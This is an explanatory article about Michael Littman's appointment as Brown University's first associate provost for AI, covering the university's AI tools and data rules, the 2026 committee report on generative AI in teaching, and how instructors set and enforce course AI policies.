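# Michael Littman as Brown University's associate provost for artificial intelligence

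## The appointment and Brown's campus-wide AI strategy

Michael Littman, a computer scientist, became the first associate provost for artificial intelligence at Brown University, a private research university in Providence, Rhode Island, on July 1, 2025. Provost Francis J. Doyle III, an engineering professor and Brown's chief academic officer, wanted one person to coordinate how the campus studies, teaches, uses and governs AI. Much of the work since Littman started has concerned generative AI, software such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that produces text, images, code or other material on request.

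Littman earned his doctorate at Brown in 1996 and joined its faculty in 2012, after Brown had turned him down five times, according to Baek in *Brown Alumni Magazine Interviews Michael Littman About His New Role*. His field is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by letting it act and adjusting it according to the results. He told Scallan (2026), in *From teaching machines to teaching people*, that he came to the field as a college student in the 1980s by writing a program that learned tic-tac-toe on his home computer. He was interested in how feedback at the end of a game can show a player what it should have done at the beginning. From 2022 to 2025 he directed the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, where he oversaw an annual budget of $200 million. He was also a lead author of the 2023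 update to the federal government's strategic plan for AI research, and says he learned of that assignment on his first day.

### The search and the provost's charge

Accounts differ on when the search began. According to Baek, Littman saw the job on Brown's employee portal in April 2024 and applied in October. *Brown names Michael Littman inaugural Associate Provost for AI*, in the student newspaper The Brown Daily Herald, reports that the faculty first heard of the search in late August 2024. Both could be right if the job was advertised before the search was announced, though neither account states this. The Herald also reports that the appointment is for three years, so it would end in the summer of 2028 if the term began on Littman's first day.

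Doyle named Littman at a faculty meeting on December 3, 2024, and wrote to the campus the next day. Littman still had half a year to serve at the NSF, so he began in January 2025 in a planning capacity and spent the first two months meeting campus leaders. He described the job to Baek as half in the provost's office and half in the computer science department. He still teaches a little. His Brown CS faculty page, *Michael L. Littman*, lists no course for fall 2026 and one on robot design for spring 2027.

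The fullest statement of his duties is Doyle's letter, Brown University's *Michael Littman Appointed as Brown’s Inaugural Associate Provost for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Littman reports directly to the provost. He leads a coordinating committee that is supposed to keep academic projects and administrative functions in step. Beyond that he has four duties:

- In research, he coordinates AI-related work across campus, supports student research and leads efforts to win outside funding.
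- In education, he expands opportunities for students in all disciplines, the arts and humanities included, to engage with AI.
- In operations, he advises administrative units on adopting AI, together with the Office of Information Technology (OIT).
- Outside the university, he builds partnerships with public and private organizations.

Littman lists five areas, which he took from the job advertisement: research, teaching, operations, policy and communication. The first three match Doyle's letter. Communication roughly corresponds to a line in which Doyle asks him to expand public engagement in AI. Fundraising and outside partnerships are prominent in the letter but are not separate areas on Littman's list. Policy is harder to match to the letter, because Doyle asked for "strategic leadership" on the governance of AI but did not say who would make the rules. In *AI Guidelines for Brown Communicators*,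 the university's communications staff say that they expect the associate provost to lead on AI policy and that their own guidelines are not a policy.

Doyle's letter gave Littman access to the provost, a committee to lead and a mandate to advise. Doyle mentioned no budget or staff for the post, and gave it no authority over courses or what OIT buys. Brown may have settled some of this in documents it has not published. Still, the job differs from Littman's at the NSF, where he decided which research to fund.

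Doyle told a campus council in December 2024 that the use of AI in class was up to instructors, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *After appointing provost, more AI initiatives are coming to Brown*. He said again in Brown University's *Q&A* (2026) that faculty have "full agency" over their own policies, and Littman said in the same interview that nothing could be done "by fiat." Doyle also appointed the committee on generative AI in teaching that Littman co-chaired, which sent its recommendations to Doyle. Littman can propose a policy and gather support for it, but the published documents give him no power to impose one.

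Littman has twice described his post as unusual. Before he started, he told the student newspaper that no other school like Brown had such a role, so he had nobody to copy (The Brown Daily Herald, *Singer, unicycler and computer scientist*). By August 2025 he had narrowed the claim. In Brown University's *Q&A with Michael Littman* (2025), he said that other institutions had hired people to look after one or two of the areas his post covers, but that he knew of none that had put all of them in a single role.

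That claim is best taken as Littman's unverified impression, based on what he had come across. He named none of the institutions with partial versions of the job and offered no survey of the field. The teaching committee later compared Brown with a dozen other universities, including Harvard, Stanford and Michigan, but it looked at their guidance on teaching and learning, not at who runs AI for them. The claim also depends on what counts as the same job, since a chief AI officer with slightly different duties might or might not qualify.

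### AI in research

Doyle named the strategy's four headings at that December 2024 council meeting: "knowing, enhancing, protecting and creating." The Brown Daily Herald reported them without definitions. Doyle also counted more than 70 faculty members who had pursued AI-related grants over the previous five years. That figure predates Littman's appointment, so it is a useful baseline for judging whether coordination later increased the number.

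Littman divides the research side into research on AI itself and research in other fields that AI can help with. The first includes how to make AI work better and how to use it responsibly. Brown has done this kind of research for decades in computer science, engineering, applied mathematics and neuroscience. For the second, Littman gives the example of particle physics in Brown University's 2025 interview. Particle collisions in an accelerator produce data faster than anyone can store it, so physicists use AI to decide, as the data arrive, which of it is scientifically interesting enough to keep.

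The distinction matters for Littman's job because the two kinds of research need different help. AI researchers already know the tools, but a physicist or a historian may need someone to explain which questions AI can and cannot answer. Littman says he saw the need for that kind of education grow during his years at the NSF.

The second kind dominated a 2026 alumni evening in San Francisco featuring Littman and Brenda Rubenstein, a chemist and physicist who directs Brown's Data Science Institute. Brown University's *Transcending the boundaries of AI and science at Brown* describes the event. Rubenstein spoke about Brown researchers who are gathering large amounts of data on the structure of RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions within cells, and who hope AI will find patterns that people have missed. She also argued that AI gives scientists a cheap first test of a hypothesis.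 The test may be inaccurate, but it can show whether an idea deserves a proper experiment, which she thought could take years off some projects.

Littman discussed collaboration across departments, which he called a particular strength of Brown's. Rubenstein gave the example of her deputy director, Holly Case, who is a historian. All of this was work in progress, described to a friendly audience. The account includes no finished result from the RNA work and credits none of that work to Littman's office, so it is better evidence of what Brown wants to promote than of what the new post has achieved.

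In October 2025, the teaching committee released a feedback form open to anyone at Brown, and 105 faculty members responded. Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) reports that 39% of them used generative AI at least weekly in their work as experts in their field. The share was 62% in the life sciences and 25% in the humanities and arts. Respondents were self-selected, and the committee warned against treating them as representative, but a gap that wide suggests that a single research support program would suit some departments much better than others.

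### Rules for researchers

Researchers at Brown have to piece together the rules on using generative AI in their work from several documents, some of which appear to predate Littman's appointment. In *Exploring Generative Artificial Intelligence Resources at Brown*, an undated guide from the university's computing center, Duong and Xu wrote that Brown had no official university-wide AI policy. The baseline rules that the teaching committee proposed in July 2026 would cover teaching and learning, but not most research.

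The firmest rule concerns data. Brown sorts data by risk, with Level 3 the most sensitive. Brown OIT's *Generative AI as a Research Tool* tells researchers not to put Level 2 or Level 3 data, or any proprietary algorithms or code, into AI tools. The page still calls Google's Gemini chatbot by its earlier name, Bard, which suggests the page is old. Brown OIT's *Protecting Information When Using AI Tools* allows an exception to the ban when Brown has a contract with the supplier that protects the data. Whether a researcher can use a tool therefore often depends more on whether Brown has such a contract than on what the tool can do.

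In an earlier letter, Brown's provost's office referred researchers to the research office's initial guidance on how generative AI affects public disclosure and whether an invention can still be patented. The guidance may be relevant to scientists considering describing an unpublished invention to a chatbot.

One of the teaching committee's principles asks students and faculty to take honest responsibility for their work, and cites Brown's guidelines on authorship in scholarly publications. Taking responsibility "can include" explaining when and how they used generative AI. *Brown University AI Policy*, a summary by Trinka, a company that sells writing software, makes the duty sound stricter. It says that authors must disclose AI use in the methods, the acknowledgments or a separate statement, and that they are responsible for the accuracy of everything the tool produced. This is a vendor's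 paraphrase, so it is worth checking against the authorship guidelines before relying on it.

### The university as a small town

Littman's plans for administration start from his view of Brown as a little city, with chefs, police officers, accountants and booksellers as well as professors. In Ocean State Media's *A chat with Brown University’s new AI administrator*, he said that if a university tries AI across all these services, it can tell the rest of the world what worked, and also say "we tried that. It didn't work."

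Using the campus as a test site for others is an attractive idea, and reporting what fails is the valuable part, because organizations seldom publicize their failed software projects. But it only works if someone decides beforehand what would count as failure, measures it, and publishes the results. Littman described the goal but no procedure for doing this.

In August 2025, Littman wanted to begin by automating or simplifying some of the university's paperwork, after talking to the people who do it. He also wanted AI to make campus IT systems less painful, naming Canvas, Ask and Banner, which students and faculty use for course materials, advising and registration. Neither he nor Doyle mentioned the paperwork or the three systems in their joint interview a year later, though the interview was about teaching, so the omission proves little. The public evidence for this part of the strategy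 still consists only of stated plans.

### The tools Brown provides

As of late 2026, Brown has made the most visible progress on access to AI tools. OIT and the university's computing center, CCV, run these services. Littman's formal role is to advise, and he has also helped explain the services in public.

The first came in spring 2025, before he took office, when students gained access through their Brown accounts to two Google products: Gemini, a chatbot, and NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents users upload. Staff and faculty have them too. OIT cleared both for Level 3 data, and Littman told the student newspaper that the arrangement prevents Google from training its models on university data. But according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown begins to implement University-wide AI tools* (2025), the chief information officer, Christopher Keith, said that a few OIT staff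 can read individual usage logs, including the content of chats, in "specific and rare situations."

Littman argued that, in fairness, people on campus should not need their own money to use such tools. A premium subscription typically cost about $20 a month at the time. The Google arrangement, which comes at no cost to Brown, only partly meets that aim. Brown OIT's undated guide *Google Gemini Chat and NotebookLM AI Services* explains that the arrangement excludes the premium versions and has limits, such as five in-depth research queries a month. Students who can pay for a better model therefore still have an advantage. The teaching committee made the same point in July 2026 when it recommended that Brown offer more tools, subject to cost and privacy, and give OIT more resources to support them.

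Among the 697 people who answered the October 2025 form, 24% used Brown's free Gemini service, while 63% used ChatGPT, most of them without paying. Some students the newspaper interviewed that autumn did not know Brown had an arrangement with Google.

Meanwhile, Brown had begun to build its own services. Doyle had told the council in December 2024 that he wanted an AI "sandbox" in which the university keeps control of the data people enter, and that he was negotiating with large companies over a prototype. The first product for the whole campus, Transcribe, came out on October 20, 2025. It turns recorded speech into text, and Keith said it performed better than similar commercial services and cost much less. Littman expected it to help social scientists who work with interviews. As of the July 2026 report, however, Brown had approved Transcribe only up to Level 2, so those researchers could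 not use it for their most sensitive recordings while OIT sought the higher clearance.

LibreChat was still a plan in late 2025 but is now in service. It lets users reach models from several companies through one Brown login and gives each user some free credits every month. Brown CCV's user guide, *LibreChat*, is undated but recent enough to include GPT-5.6. It says users will generally have access to the two latest versions of leading models that meet Brown's security requirements. LibreChat goes further toward Littman's aim of equal access than the Google arrangement did, but only until a user's credits run out.

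Brown CCV gives data privacy as the main reason for running such services in-house. In response to campus concerns about sustainability, it has also added a meter to some of them that estimates the carbon footprint of their use. Brown CCV's *LibreChat Data Handling* states that data never leaves the university's infrastructure, but it also explains that the models run on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so users' questions must be sent there to be answered. Brown stores the conversations on its own machines, users can delete them, and the two companies do not retain the data for training.

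## The 2026 committee report on generative AI in teaching

When Littman took office, Brown had no university-wide rule on when students could use AI tools. In March 2025, Doyle had asked the Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee to recommend how Brown should respond to the technology in its courses. Littman co-chaired the committee with Eric Kaldor, who directs assessment programs at the Sheridan Center, which helps Brown's instructors with their teaching. Brown released the committee's final report in July 2026. The members agreed on the recommendations by consensus, and the report credits none of them to Littman or any other individual.

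### The charge and the review

Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Charge* identifies the key question as how Brown can best use generative AI to support teaching and learning. It explicitly sets aside whether Brown should use the technology at all, because the tools were already so widespread. The committee could still defend courses without AI, and it did. But it had little room to recommend that Brown as a whole avoid the technology, which some people wanted. On the committee's feedback form, 21 graduate and medical students wrote that they wanted their department or the university to oppose AI use.

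Recruiting for the committee began in September 2024, before Brown named Littman to his post, and he became co-chair in spring 2025. The 13 members were all faculty or staff, although the committee later adopted the principle that Brown should involve students in designing the rules. The equivalent committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology included undergraduates and graduate students, according to MIT (2026).

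In Brown University's August 2026 interview, Littman said the committee's work changed direction when a member asked how it related to the Open Curriculum, which lets Brown undergraduates choose their courses without a core of general requirements. After that, he said, the committee stopped trying to solve the problem globally and focused on what AI meant for Brown.

Doyle received a full draft in February 2026. Between March and May, the co-chairs presented it to the university's academic priorities committee, the deans, department chairs, faculty and teaching staff. A committee of the Corporation, Brown's governing body, also discussed it. The generative AI committee listed no such session for students and did not record what changed after February, so an outsider cannot tell whether the review softened any recommendations.

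### How the committee gathered its evidence

The committee's charge was to survey faculty, review existing student surveys, and hold focus groups. It instead relied on its open feedback form, which ran from October 1 to October 22, 2025, and on interviews in 10 campus units that support students or technology. The committee explained that Brown requires six months of planning for any survey that includes students. That is a fair reason for not surveying students, but the rule, as the committee describes it, would not have prevented a separate survey of faculty.

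The main text of the report gives the number of responses as 693, but an appendix gives 697, which matches the sum of the group counts: 147 undergraduates, 276 graduate and medical students, 105 faculty and 169 staff. The committee did not explain the difference, but four responses are too few to matter much. Self-selection is a much bigger problem. The committee assumed that people with strong views were more likely to respond, so it warned against treating the respondents as representative.

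The committee had better data on course policies. Three master's students analyzed almost 3,000 syllabi from the academic years 2023-24 and 2024-25. They sorted the AI policies by content using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Running it locally kept the syllabi out of commercial tools that might retain them. The committee estimated that without a language model it would have had to settle for a sample of 100 to 200 syllabi a year. It did not report checking the model's sorting against a human reader's, so the split between types of policy is less certain than the number of syllabi might suggest.

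To compare Brown with 12 other universities, committee members gave Google's Gemini 48 documents and asked it to summarize each institution's policies and find common themes. The summaries did not distinguish teaching centers' advice from official university policy, which was the most important distinction for a committee deciding whether Brown needed an official policy. Members rechecked and corrected the examples they cited, and judged that Gemini had saved them only a modest amount of time.

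### What people at Brown reported

The committee's figures show people using generative AI often and worrying about it at the same time.

| Share of respondents who | Undergraduates | Graduate and medical students | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| use generative AI daily or weekly | 56% | 67% | 56–58% |
| worry about long-term learning | 88% | 73% | 95% |
| worry about effects on cognitive ability | 87% | 79% | 80% |
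| worry about student cheating | 74% | 61% | 75% |

Even among undergraduates who used the tools daily, 78% were concerned about reduced long-term learning. This makes it harder to dismiss the worry as prejudice from people who have never tried the tools, though it doesn't show that the harm is real.

In his letter to the campus, Brown University's *GAITL Report and Next Steps for GenAI* (2026), Doyle described a "classroom disconnect" in which a large majority of student respondents used AI to learn new concepts while faculty used it mainly in research. The committee reported that 41% of undergraduates and 54% of graduate and medical students said they used AI daily or weekly to learn new material, so Doyle's "large majority" holds only if it includes occasional users.

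The contrast between research and teaching is also modest. Of the 105 faculty respondents, 39% used AI at least weekly as experts and 32% did so as instructors, a difference of about seven people. The difference comes from the life and physical sciences. In the social sciences the two figures were equal, and in the humanities and arts slightly more faculty used AI for teaching than for research.

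Only about a quarter of faculty respondents asked students to use AI in their courses, most often to criticize its output or reflect on their own use. Instructors' rules closely matched their own habits. Among faculty who never used AI, 95% had at least one course that allowed none, compared with 8% of those who used it daily. The survey doesn't establish whether the habits or the rules came first. Some instructors might both avoid AI and ban it because they are skeptical of it, while others might ban it partly because they are unfamiliar with it. The rules students face may therefore depend on the instructor's experience with AI as well as on the subject.

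Undergraduates disagreed about bans on generative AI. In open-ended answers, 21 named a ban as the most helpful course policy and 11 named it as the most unhelpful. The Brown Daily Herald's *University report finds split AI adoption patterns, concerns of risks* quotes Nick Burleson, an undergraduate, as saying that "nobody has a clue of what to do."

The form's weakest data are on how students use AI in their assignments. Only 4% of undergraduates and 11% of graduate and medical students said they had used it to write first drafts. But the committee also reported that 60% of the graduate and medical students who used AI daily had done so, and daily users made up 39% of those students. If everyone had answered the question, daily users alone would have brought the overall figure above 23%, so many people probably skipped it. Roughly 40 undergraduates said they used AI daily, but only nine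 of them answered the question. The low drafting figures are therefore poor evidence that students rarely have AI do their writing. The committee cited surveys in the United States and Britain in which a quarter of students admitted submitting assignments completed by AI.

### The gap between faculty answers and syllabi

On the form, 81% of faculty respondents said they had a policy on AI use in their own courses. Of those, 94% said it was in the syllabus, or about 76% of all faculty respondents. In the syllabus review, however, only 22% of courses in 2023-24 and 34% in 2024-25 had a policy.

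Self-selection could explain much of this gap, since instructors who have thought about AI are more likely both to write a policy and to fill in a form about it. Faculty also answered in October 2025, in the academic year after the last syllabi in the review, and the committee thought the share with a policy had probably risen by then. But if it had risen by another 12 percentage points, as it did the year before, it would have reached only 46%, so timing alone could explain the whole gap only if instructors had begun adding policies much faster. The form also counted instructors, while the review counted courses, so an instructor with a policy in only some of their courses could still answer yes.

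The syllabi are better evidence of what students saw in those two years because they do not depend on who chose to respond, but they are poor evidence about 2026. The newest syllabi in the review were more than a year old when Doyle said in the August interview that faculty "do not have clear policy statements in their syllabi." Reviewing the 2025-26 syllabi in the same way would have shown how much had changed.

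### Research on learning and cognition

The committee screened 148 publications and closely read about 60, covering AI literacy, detection tools, university policy and AI's effects on students. It found fairly consistent evidence that generative AI raises students' motivation and engagement and helps them remember, understand and apply material. Results for more demanding skills, such as analysis and critical judgment, were mixed and depended on the subject, what students already knew and whether an instructor guided the work. The committee saw a risk that, without such guidance, students would rely too much on the tools, lose skills and become worse at monitoring their own thinking.

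The committee called the evidence for part of this warning "increasing and strong," but its account of the research suggests more caution. At least 17 systematic reviews or meta-analyses appeared in 2024 and 2025, but they drew on very few original studies. Many of those studies had small samples, and few followed students for long. Both undergraduates and faculty were most concerned about long-term learning, the outcome on which researchers have the least evidence. The findings give instructors good reason to structure how students use AI, but they cannot yet show how much unstructured use over a whole degree would harm students.

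Some of the evidence on social effects is weaker still. The committee cited *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Man and colleagues, 2025) for its claim that punitive or unclear policies contribute to secrecy and shame. The paper draws on 2024 interviews with 17 computing students at seven North American universities. Seven of the students brought up shame or stigma unprompted, and some felt it even where the instructor allowed AI. One described a seminar where students were allowed to use the tools but avoided them because they feared that others would look down on them or suspect them of cheating. Clear rules may still help, but permission alone did not remove the shame for these students.

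### Six recommendations

The committee's six recommendations fall into three phases:

- **Near term:** publish baseline rules for the whole university, which departments and instructors can replace with their own, and provide more AI tools through the Office of Information Technology.
- **Medium term:** train faculty and staff in AI literacy, and update the academic codes, Brown's rules on honest academic work, to deal with generative AI. By AI literacy the committee means understanding the technology, its strengths and weaknesses, its effects on people and how to use it responsibly.
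- **Long term:** build a coalition of universities to set standards for AI in teaching, and create an AI literacy label for courses in the catalog.

The committee's most ambitious proposal is a coalition of universities that would use their combined purchasing power to make suppliers disclose how much power and water their data centers use, and let universities change default settings and switch off features that harm learning. Technology companies increasingly build AI into word processors and library databases, so a student in a course that bans AI can use it without meaning to. No single instructor could obtain these concessions, and Brown alone might not have enough influence.

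Ten principles accompany the recommendations. Under several of them, instructors should explain their expectations and the reasons for them, whether they require AI or restrict it. They should assess how students work as well as what they hand in, because the purpose of an exercise is usually learning rather than the finished product. Students remain responsible for everything they submit.

Another principle is that instructors should be mindful of students who refuse to use AI. In practice this means announcing any AI requirement in the syllabus so that those students can choose another course. That works well for electives under the Open Curriculum, but less well for courses that a student's major requires. More than a third of student respondents thought it very or extremely important that instructors let students opt out of AI assignments, but the committee did not ask instructors to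 do so.

### Judging AI help by the norms for human help

As a starting point for the baseline rules, which it did not write, the committee proposed that students should expect the same limits on help from AI as on help from other people. A classmate may quiz a student on the material, and a roommate could probably read a term paper and flag confusing passages. The committee considered it plainly wrong to pay a service to solve a take-home exam problem, and it objected less strongly to getting a custom outline for a required paper from a professor at another school. By the same reasoning, a student could ask a chatbot for practice questions but could not submit its answer to an exam problem.

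The comparison is useful because students already have some sense of what help is fair, and because it does not need rewriting whenever a company releases a new product. It also avoids a blanket rule for or against AI. The committee cited two universities that had chosen opposite defaults. Duke tells instructors that unauthorized AI use is cheating, while Michigan allows students to use AI to enhance their learning unless an instructor expressly forbids it.

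Stanford had adopted almost the same idea in February 2023. Unless an instructor says otherwise, Stanford students must treat AI like help from another person, may not use it to complete a substantial part of an assignment or exam, and should disclose anything beyond incidental use. Stanford University's *AIWG* (2025), an October 2025 presentation by the university's Academic Integrity Working Group, reported that students still wanted explicit course policies with examples. Much of their confusion came from instructors setting different rules, sometimes for sections of the same course. Brown's proposal would also let instructors set their own rules, so a baseline would mainly help students in courses that have no rule.

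The working group also found that students and faculty disagreed about what was reasonable to expect outside the classroom. This is a serious problem for the comparison with human help. The committee acknowledged that the norms for such help are often unwritten, and disagreements about them also affect any baseline that relies on them. Some Stanford students saw a chatbot as a "24-7 TA," and asking a TA for help is normally fine, but someone who sees the same chatbot as a ghostwriter would conclude the opposite.

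Human help also has limits that AI help does not. A roommate may read one draft, but probably not thirty, and asking takes some nerve. One student told Hou and colleagues that asking a person means reading their tone and noticing whether they are in a rush, whereas with ChatGPT "you don't have to be polite." Existing norms developed under those limits, so they mostly cover the kind of help and hardly address the amount. A student could get thirty rounds of comments, each acceptable under those norms, and end up with a paper that reflects little of their own judgment.

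A chatbot can also switch roles within a single conversation. In interviews with 26 students, *The New Calculator?* (2025) identified three roles for AI: tutor, assistant and partner for generating ideas. Each has a human counterpart, which supports the comparison. But a student who begins by asking for an explanation can have a full solution a minute later, without ever deciding to have someone else do the work. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) describes how one piece of submitted work can combine a student's own framing of the problem with generated code, generated tests and later human edits, a mix that is hard to match to any one kind of human help.

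People who help can also be held responsible. Stanford University's *Academic Honesty and Stanford's Honor Code* forbids students to give improper help as well as to accept it, so a classmate has a reason to refuse. A chatbot is not bound by an honor code. Human help also increasingly includes AI help. One student who had never used the tools told Hou and colleagues that when she asked friends for help, they gave her code from ChatGPT. The comparison still works in one respect, because it depends on the help itself and not its source, but human help is harder to use as the standard when some of it comes from AI.

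The committee recommended that the academic codes address whether a student's thoughts are still the student's own after brainstorming with AI as one would with a colleague. This suggests that the committee had not fully settled the matter, because the question would already have an answer if the comparison with human help were enough.

In the August interview, Doyle also quoted Littman as comparing AI to an "answer key in an envelope" that every student keeps close at hand. In this comparison, AI is a temptation rather than a form of help, and the natural response is to change the test. Robert Serrano, an economics professor at Brown, did this after students used AI to cheat on a take-home exam. He told The Brown Daily Herald that such exams were "a thing of the past," and he stopped counting homework toward the final grade. The committee recognized that long arguments, research and revision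 do not fit into a supervised exam of a few hours. The comparison with human help is most useful for that longer work, where students will have access to AI whatever the rule is.

### Rules and punishment

The committee's first principle is to prefer principles of use to formal rules, because detailed rules soon go out of date. Its last is to play down punishment, because nobody can detect students' AI use with complete accuracy and because norms will change. Yet its first recommendation is a set of baseline rules, and in its proposal on the academic codes the committee called it important that "bright lines around misuse be enforced."

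This conflict is smaller than it seems, because the principles warn against *highly specific* and *highly restrictive* rules, and a general comparison with human help is neither. A baseline can also make discipline fairer. Littman said in the August interview that it is very difficult to hold students to a standard nobody has stated. The committee wanted the panel that hears academic code cases to consider the written rules at every level, from the university down to a single assignment. A student could then cite a permissive rule in their defense, and the panel could rely on a clear ban.

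The committee never said where the bright lines are, which is the harder problem. It listed questions for the codes to address, such as whether a text is still "in your own words" after AI has improved the grammar, but did not answer them. Its doubts about detection also apply to bright lines, since a serious violation can be as hard to prove as a minor one. The schedule adds to the difficulty because the baseline is a near-term task and the revision of the codes a medium-term one, so instructors could be working under new rules while the codes still lacked answers to the hardest questions.

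One way to reconcile enforcement with lighter punishment is to match the penalty to the use. *Governing Generative AI at Stanford* (Escobar Repullo, Lombardo and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a student who submits an entire AI-written paper without review should face a different penalty from one who uses AI to correct grammar. It is a student policy memo based on 20 interviews, so it doesn't show how well the proposal would work. Brown's committee proposed no scale of penalties, and the university has since asked a larger committee led by Littman to consult the campus on whether to adopt a baseline.

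## Rules and experiments in individual courses

Brown students learn how they may use AI mainly from their instructors. On August 20, 2025, seven weeks into the job, Littman wrote to the faculty and encouraged them to set guidelines for their courses. He also advised them to "think about (their) stance around the use of AI" and to "discuss (their) expectations in class," according to The Brown Daily Herald's *To ChatGPT or not to ChatGPT*.

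Most of this advice was not new. In an earlier message, Brown University's provost's office had told faculty to state clearly what they allowed but had not prescribed a policy, and the Sheridan Center already offered sample statements. When Littman introduced himself to department chairs and institute directors in September 2025, he added an offer to consult with departments and individual faculty members, and he consulted with them throughout the academic year.

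### How instructors responded

Kate Schapira, who teaches nonfiction in the English department, prohibits AI entirely. She told the newspaper that she teaches nonfiction because evidence, clarity and specificity matter to her, and that AI threatens them when the national culture already undervalues them. In her syllabus she tells students that AI won't help them become better writers, and that it wastes water and energy, pollutes heavily, is prone to inaccuracies and amplifies bias. She also fears that overreliance on AI outside the classroom could get someone fired, cause a mistake with a medication dose or convince someone that they are justified in hurting themselves or another person.

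Schapira also lets students who are overwhelmed present her with "collective demands" to change the course instead of turning to AI. She thinks using AI to cope with too much work does nothing about the problem, and that students should solve it by working with the people around them to change their conditions.

Nancy Khalek, who teaches religious studies and history, calls herself an "AI skeptic." She acknowledges the technology's potential but objects to "the anti-human aspects of some of these technologies," and she worries about evidence that chatbots can harm mental health. She discusses with her students how engaging with AI can affect their sense of self. She responds mainly by setting reflective assignments for which she considers ChatGPT neither useful nor appropriate.

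Complaints about inaccuracy lose force as the tools improve, and cleaner data centers would answer part of the environmental complaint. But a student who has a machine do the writing misses the practice, however well the machine writes. This is the best argument for a ban in a writing course, though it is weaker in courses where writing is only a way to report something else. A chatbot can also produce a plausible personal reflection, so Khalek's assignments can discourage AI use only if students care about doing the reflecting themselves.

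Aisling Dugan, a biologist, sets different AI rules for different assignments in her immunology course. Students may use AI for some but must critique what it produces. She forbids it for reading research papers, because she considers understanding them a central part of upper-level biology. "There's just some things that you have to do yourself," she said, comparing reliance on AI for such things to learning to ride a bike from it.

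Dugan also thinks AI can be a "study buddy," though she finds that it "misses the mark sometimes." She was developing a course chatbot with her teaching assistants. The teaching committee later praised such experiments at Brown, but warned that faculty and teaching assistants had no clear guidance on their responsibilities when they offer students a chatbot, or on what to tell students about its limits.

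Eric Ewing, who teaches two computer science courses on AI, bans it from homework but gives students "full rein" to use it in projects. The projects give students experience with the tools, while the homework is meant to preserve the course's learning objectives. Ewing said assignments no longer measure what they used to because students use AI. He thinks upper-level students should be allowed to use AI for coding, since anyone who doesn't is "behind everybody else."

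Dugan and Ewing each needed more than one rule within a single course, so a single rule for the whole university would be hard to write. The newspaper's examples cannot show how common each approach is.

### Proving that a student used AI

Instructors who ban AI can try to enforce the ban with an AI detector, software that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Littman mentioned several detectors in his guidance to faculty but advised against being "overly reliant" on them. "I personally don't trust any of these tools," he told the newspaper.

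Brown University's July 2026 committee report supports his distrust. The committee found that detectors produce significant numbers of false positives (human writing flagged as AI-generated) and false negatives (AI writing they miss). Detectors are also biased against non-native English speakers. Even a low error rate matters at the scale of a university, since a detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of human-written essays would flag about 100 out of every 10,000.

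A detector also gives an instructor little to show a student or a disciplinary panel, because it produces a probability without concrete evidence. It cannot distinguish between a student who had AI correct their grammar and one who had it draft the whole essay, so it is especially unsuitable for courses that allow some uses of AI and forbid others. The committee cited news reports of students who simplified their language or added mistakes on purpose to avoid accusations. It wanted staff training to explain why an academic code case should never rest entirely on a detector.

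The committee counted seven of 13 peer institutions that recommended against detectors, discouraged them or explicitly did not endorse them, and none that endorsed them. The footnote names only 12 institutions. The thirteenth may be Brown itself, but the committee did not explain the difference. Leaving one out would make the count six or seven of 12, which hardly affects the argument.

MIT's committee reached the same conclusion in August 2026. In *Your AI Policy Does Not Apply to the Person Who Wrote It*, Illingworth (2026) quotes the committee's warning that detection leads to an arms race, in which students use "humanizer" software to remove the features that detectors look for. The committee added that detectors may mistake the writing of neurodivergent students for AI output.

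Ewing relies on comparing students' work instead. In the semester before he spoke to the newspaper, he found similarly structured code from 25 students, and 22 of them admitted using AI. The similarity gave him a reason to ask, and the admissions were much better evidence than a detector score. But the method depends on students being willing to confess. The newspaper did not report what happened to the other three, who might have had an innocent explanation. It is also unknown how many students used AI but changed the code enough to avoid notice.

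Instructors who accuse a student of misusing AI may have to prove that their rule was clear, as well as that the student used AI. University of Rochester's *Developing Clear Course GenAI Policies* tells instructors that an honesty board may clear a student if the board cannot understand what the instructor expected. Brown's earlier message to faculty could have led to the same problem, because it stated that the academic code covered any "unapproved" use of AI to complete assignments but did not settle whether students may use AI when the syllabus never mentions it.

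### Littman on learning and grades

In Brown University's August 2025 interview, Littman argued against cheating with AI on the grounds that "mindless use of these tools produces mindlessness." He said students who use AI without reflecting on the subject block their own development as students and as contributors to society. He placed this argument in a long tradition of professors explaining that cheating harms the person who does it.

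Littman's warning that students harm themselves doesn't depend on calling AI use cheating, so it may reach students who don't see it that way. The teaching committee cited studies from 2002 to 2010 in which 60% of undergraduates considered copying and pasting from sources such as the internet a serious or moderate form of cheating, compared with 93% for copying from another student. The committee inferred that many students had long viewed unsupervised use of technology differently. Littman's warning is less persuasive to a student who only wants to get through a course and doesn't mind learning little.

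In the same interview, Littman described a more radical idea about grading. If AI can produce C-plus or B-minus work on almost any assignment, instructors may no longer be able to give work at that level a B-minus. "Maybe a B-minus is the new F," he said. Students working with AI could then aim for better work than AI produces alone.

He took the idea from *Teaching with AI* (2024) by José Bowen and C. Edward Watson, which the committee had assigned to its members. He called it an interesting perspective for the committee to work through. According to the committee's report, Bowen and Watson argued that chatbots could routinely produce C-level work. They recommended that instructors raise their expectations and focus assignments on what only humans can contribute. A year later, Littman put the level of chatbots' work slightly higher.

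The plan works only if students can do better work with AI than AI can do alone, and that gap is shrinking. Illingworth notes that much of the news coverage of MIT's 2026 report focused on the finding that AI can now credibly complete most undergraduate assignments. If AI earns an A on an assignment by itself, raising the passing standard leaves students no room to improve on AI's work.

A second objection is that students still need to learn skills that AI can imitate. The committee argued that they need basic fluency in their field, partly so they can judge what AI produces. A first-year student who writes a B-minus essay without help gets practice that a student who submits a chatbot's B-minus essay misses. Most students also have to write at that level before they can write better, so treating the two essays alike would penalize students for being beginners.

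Instructors could respond by judging early, supervised work by the student's progress and setting a higher standard for a final project in which AI is allowed. The committee favored having students do key parts of large projects in class, with frequent feedback that has little or no effect on the grade. Instructors can then see how the work is developing, and students may be less tempted to turn to AI just before a deadline.

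### Agentic Studio

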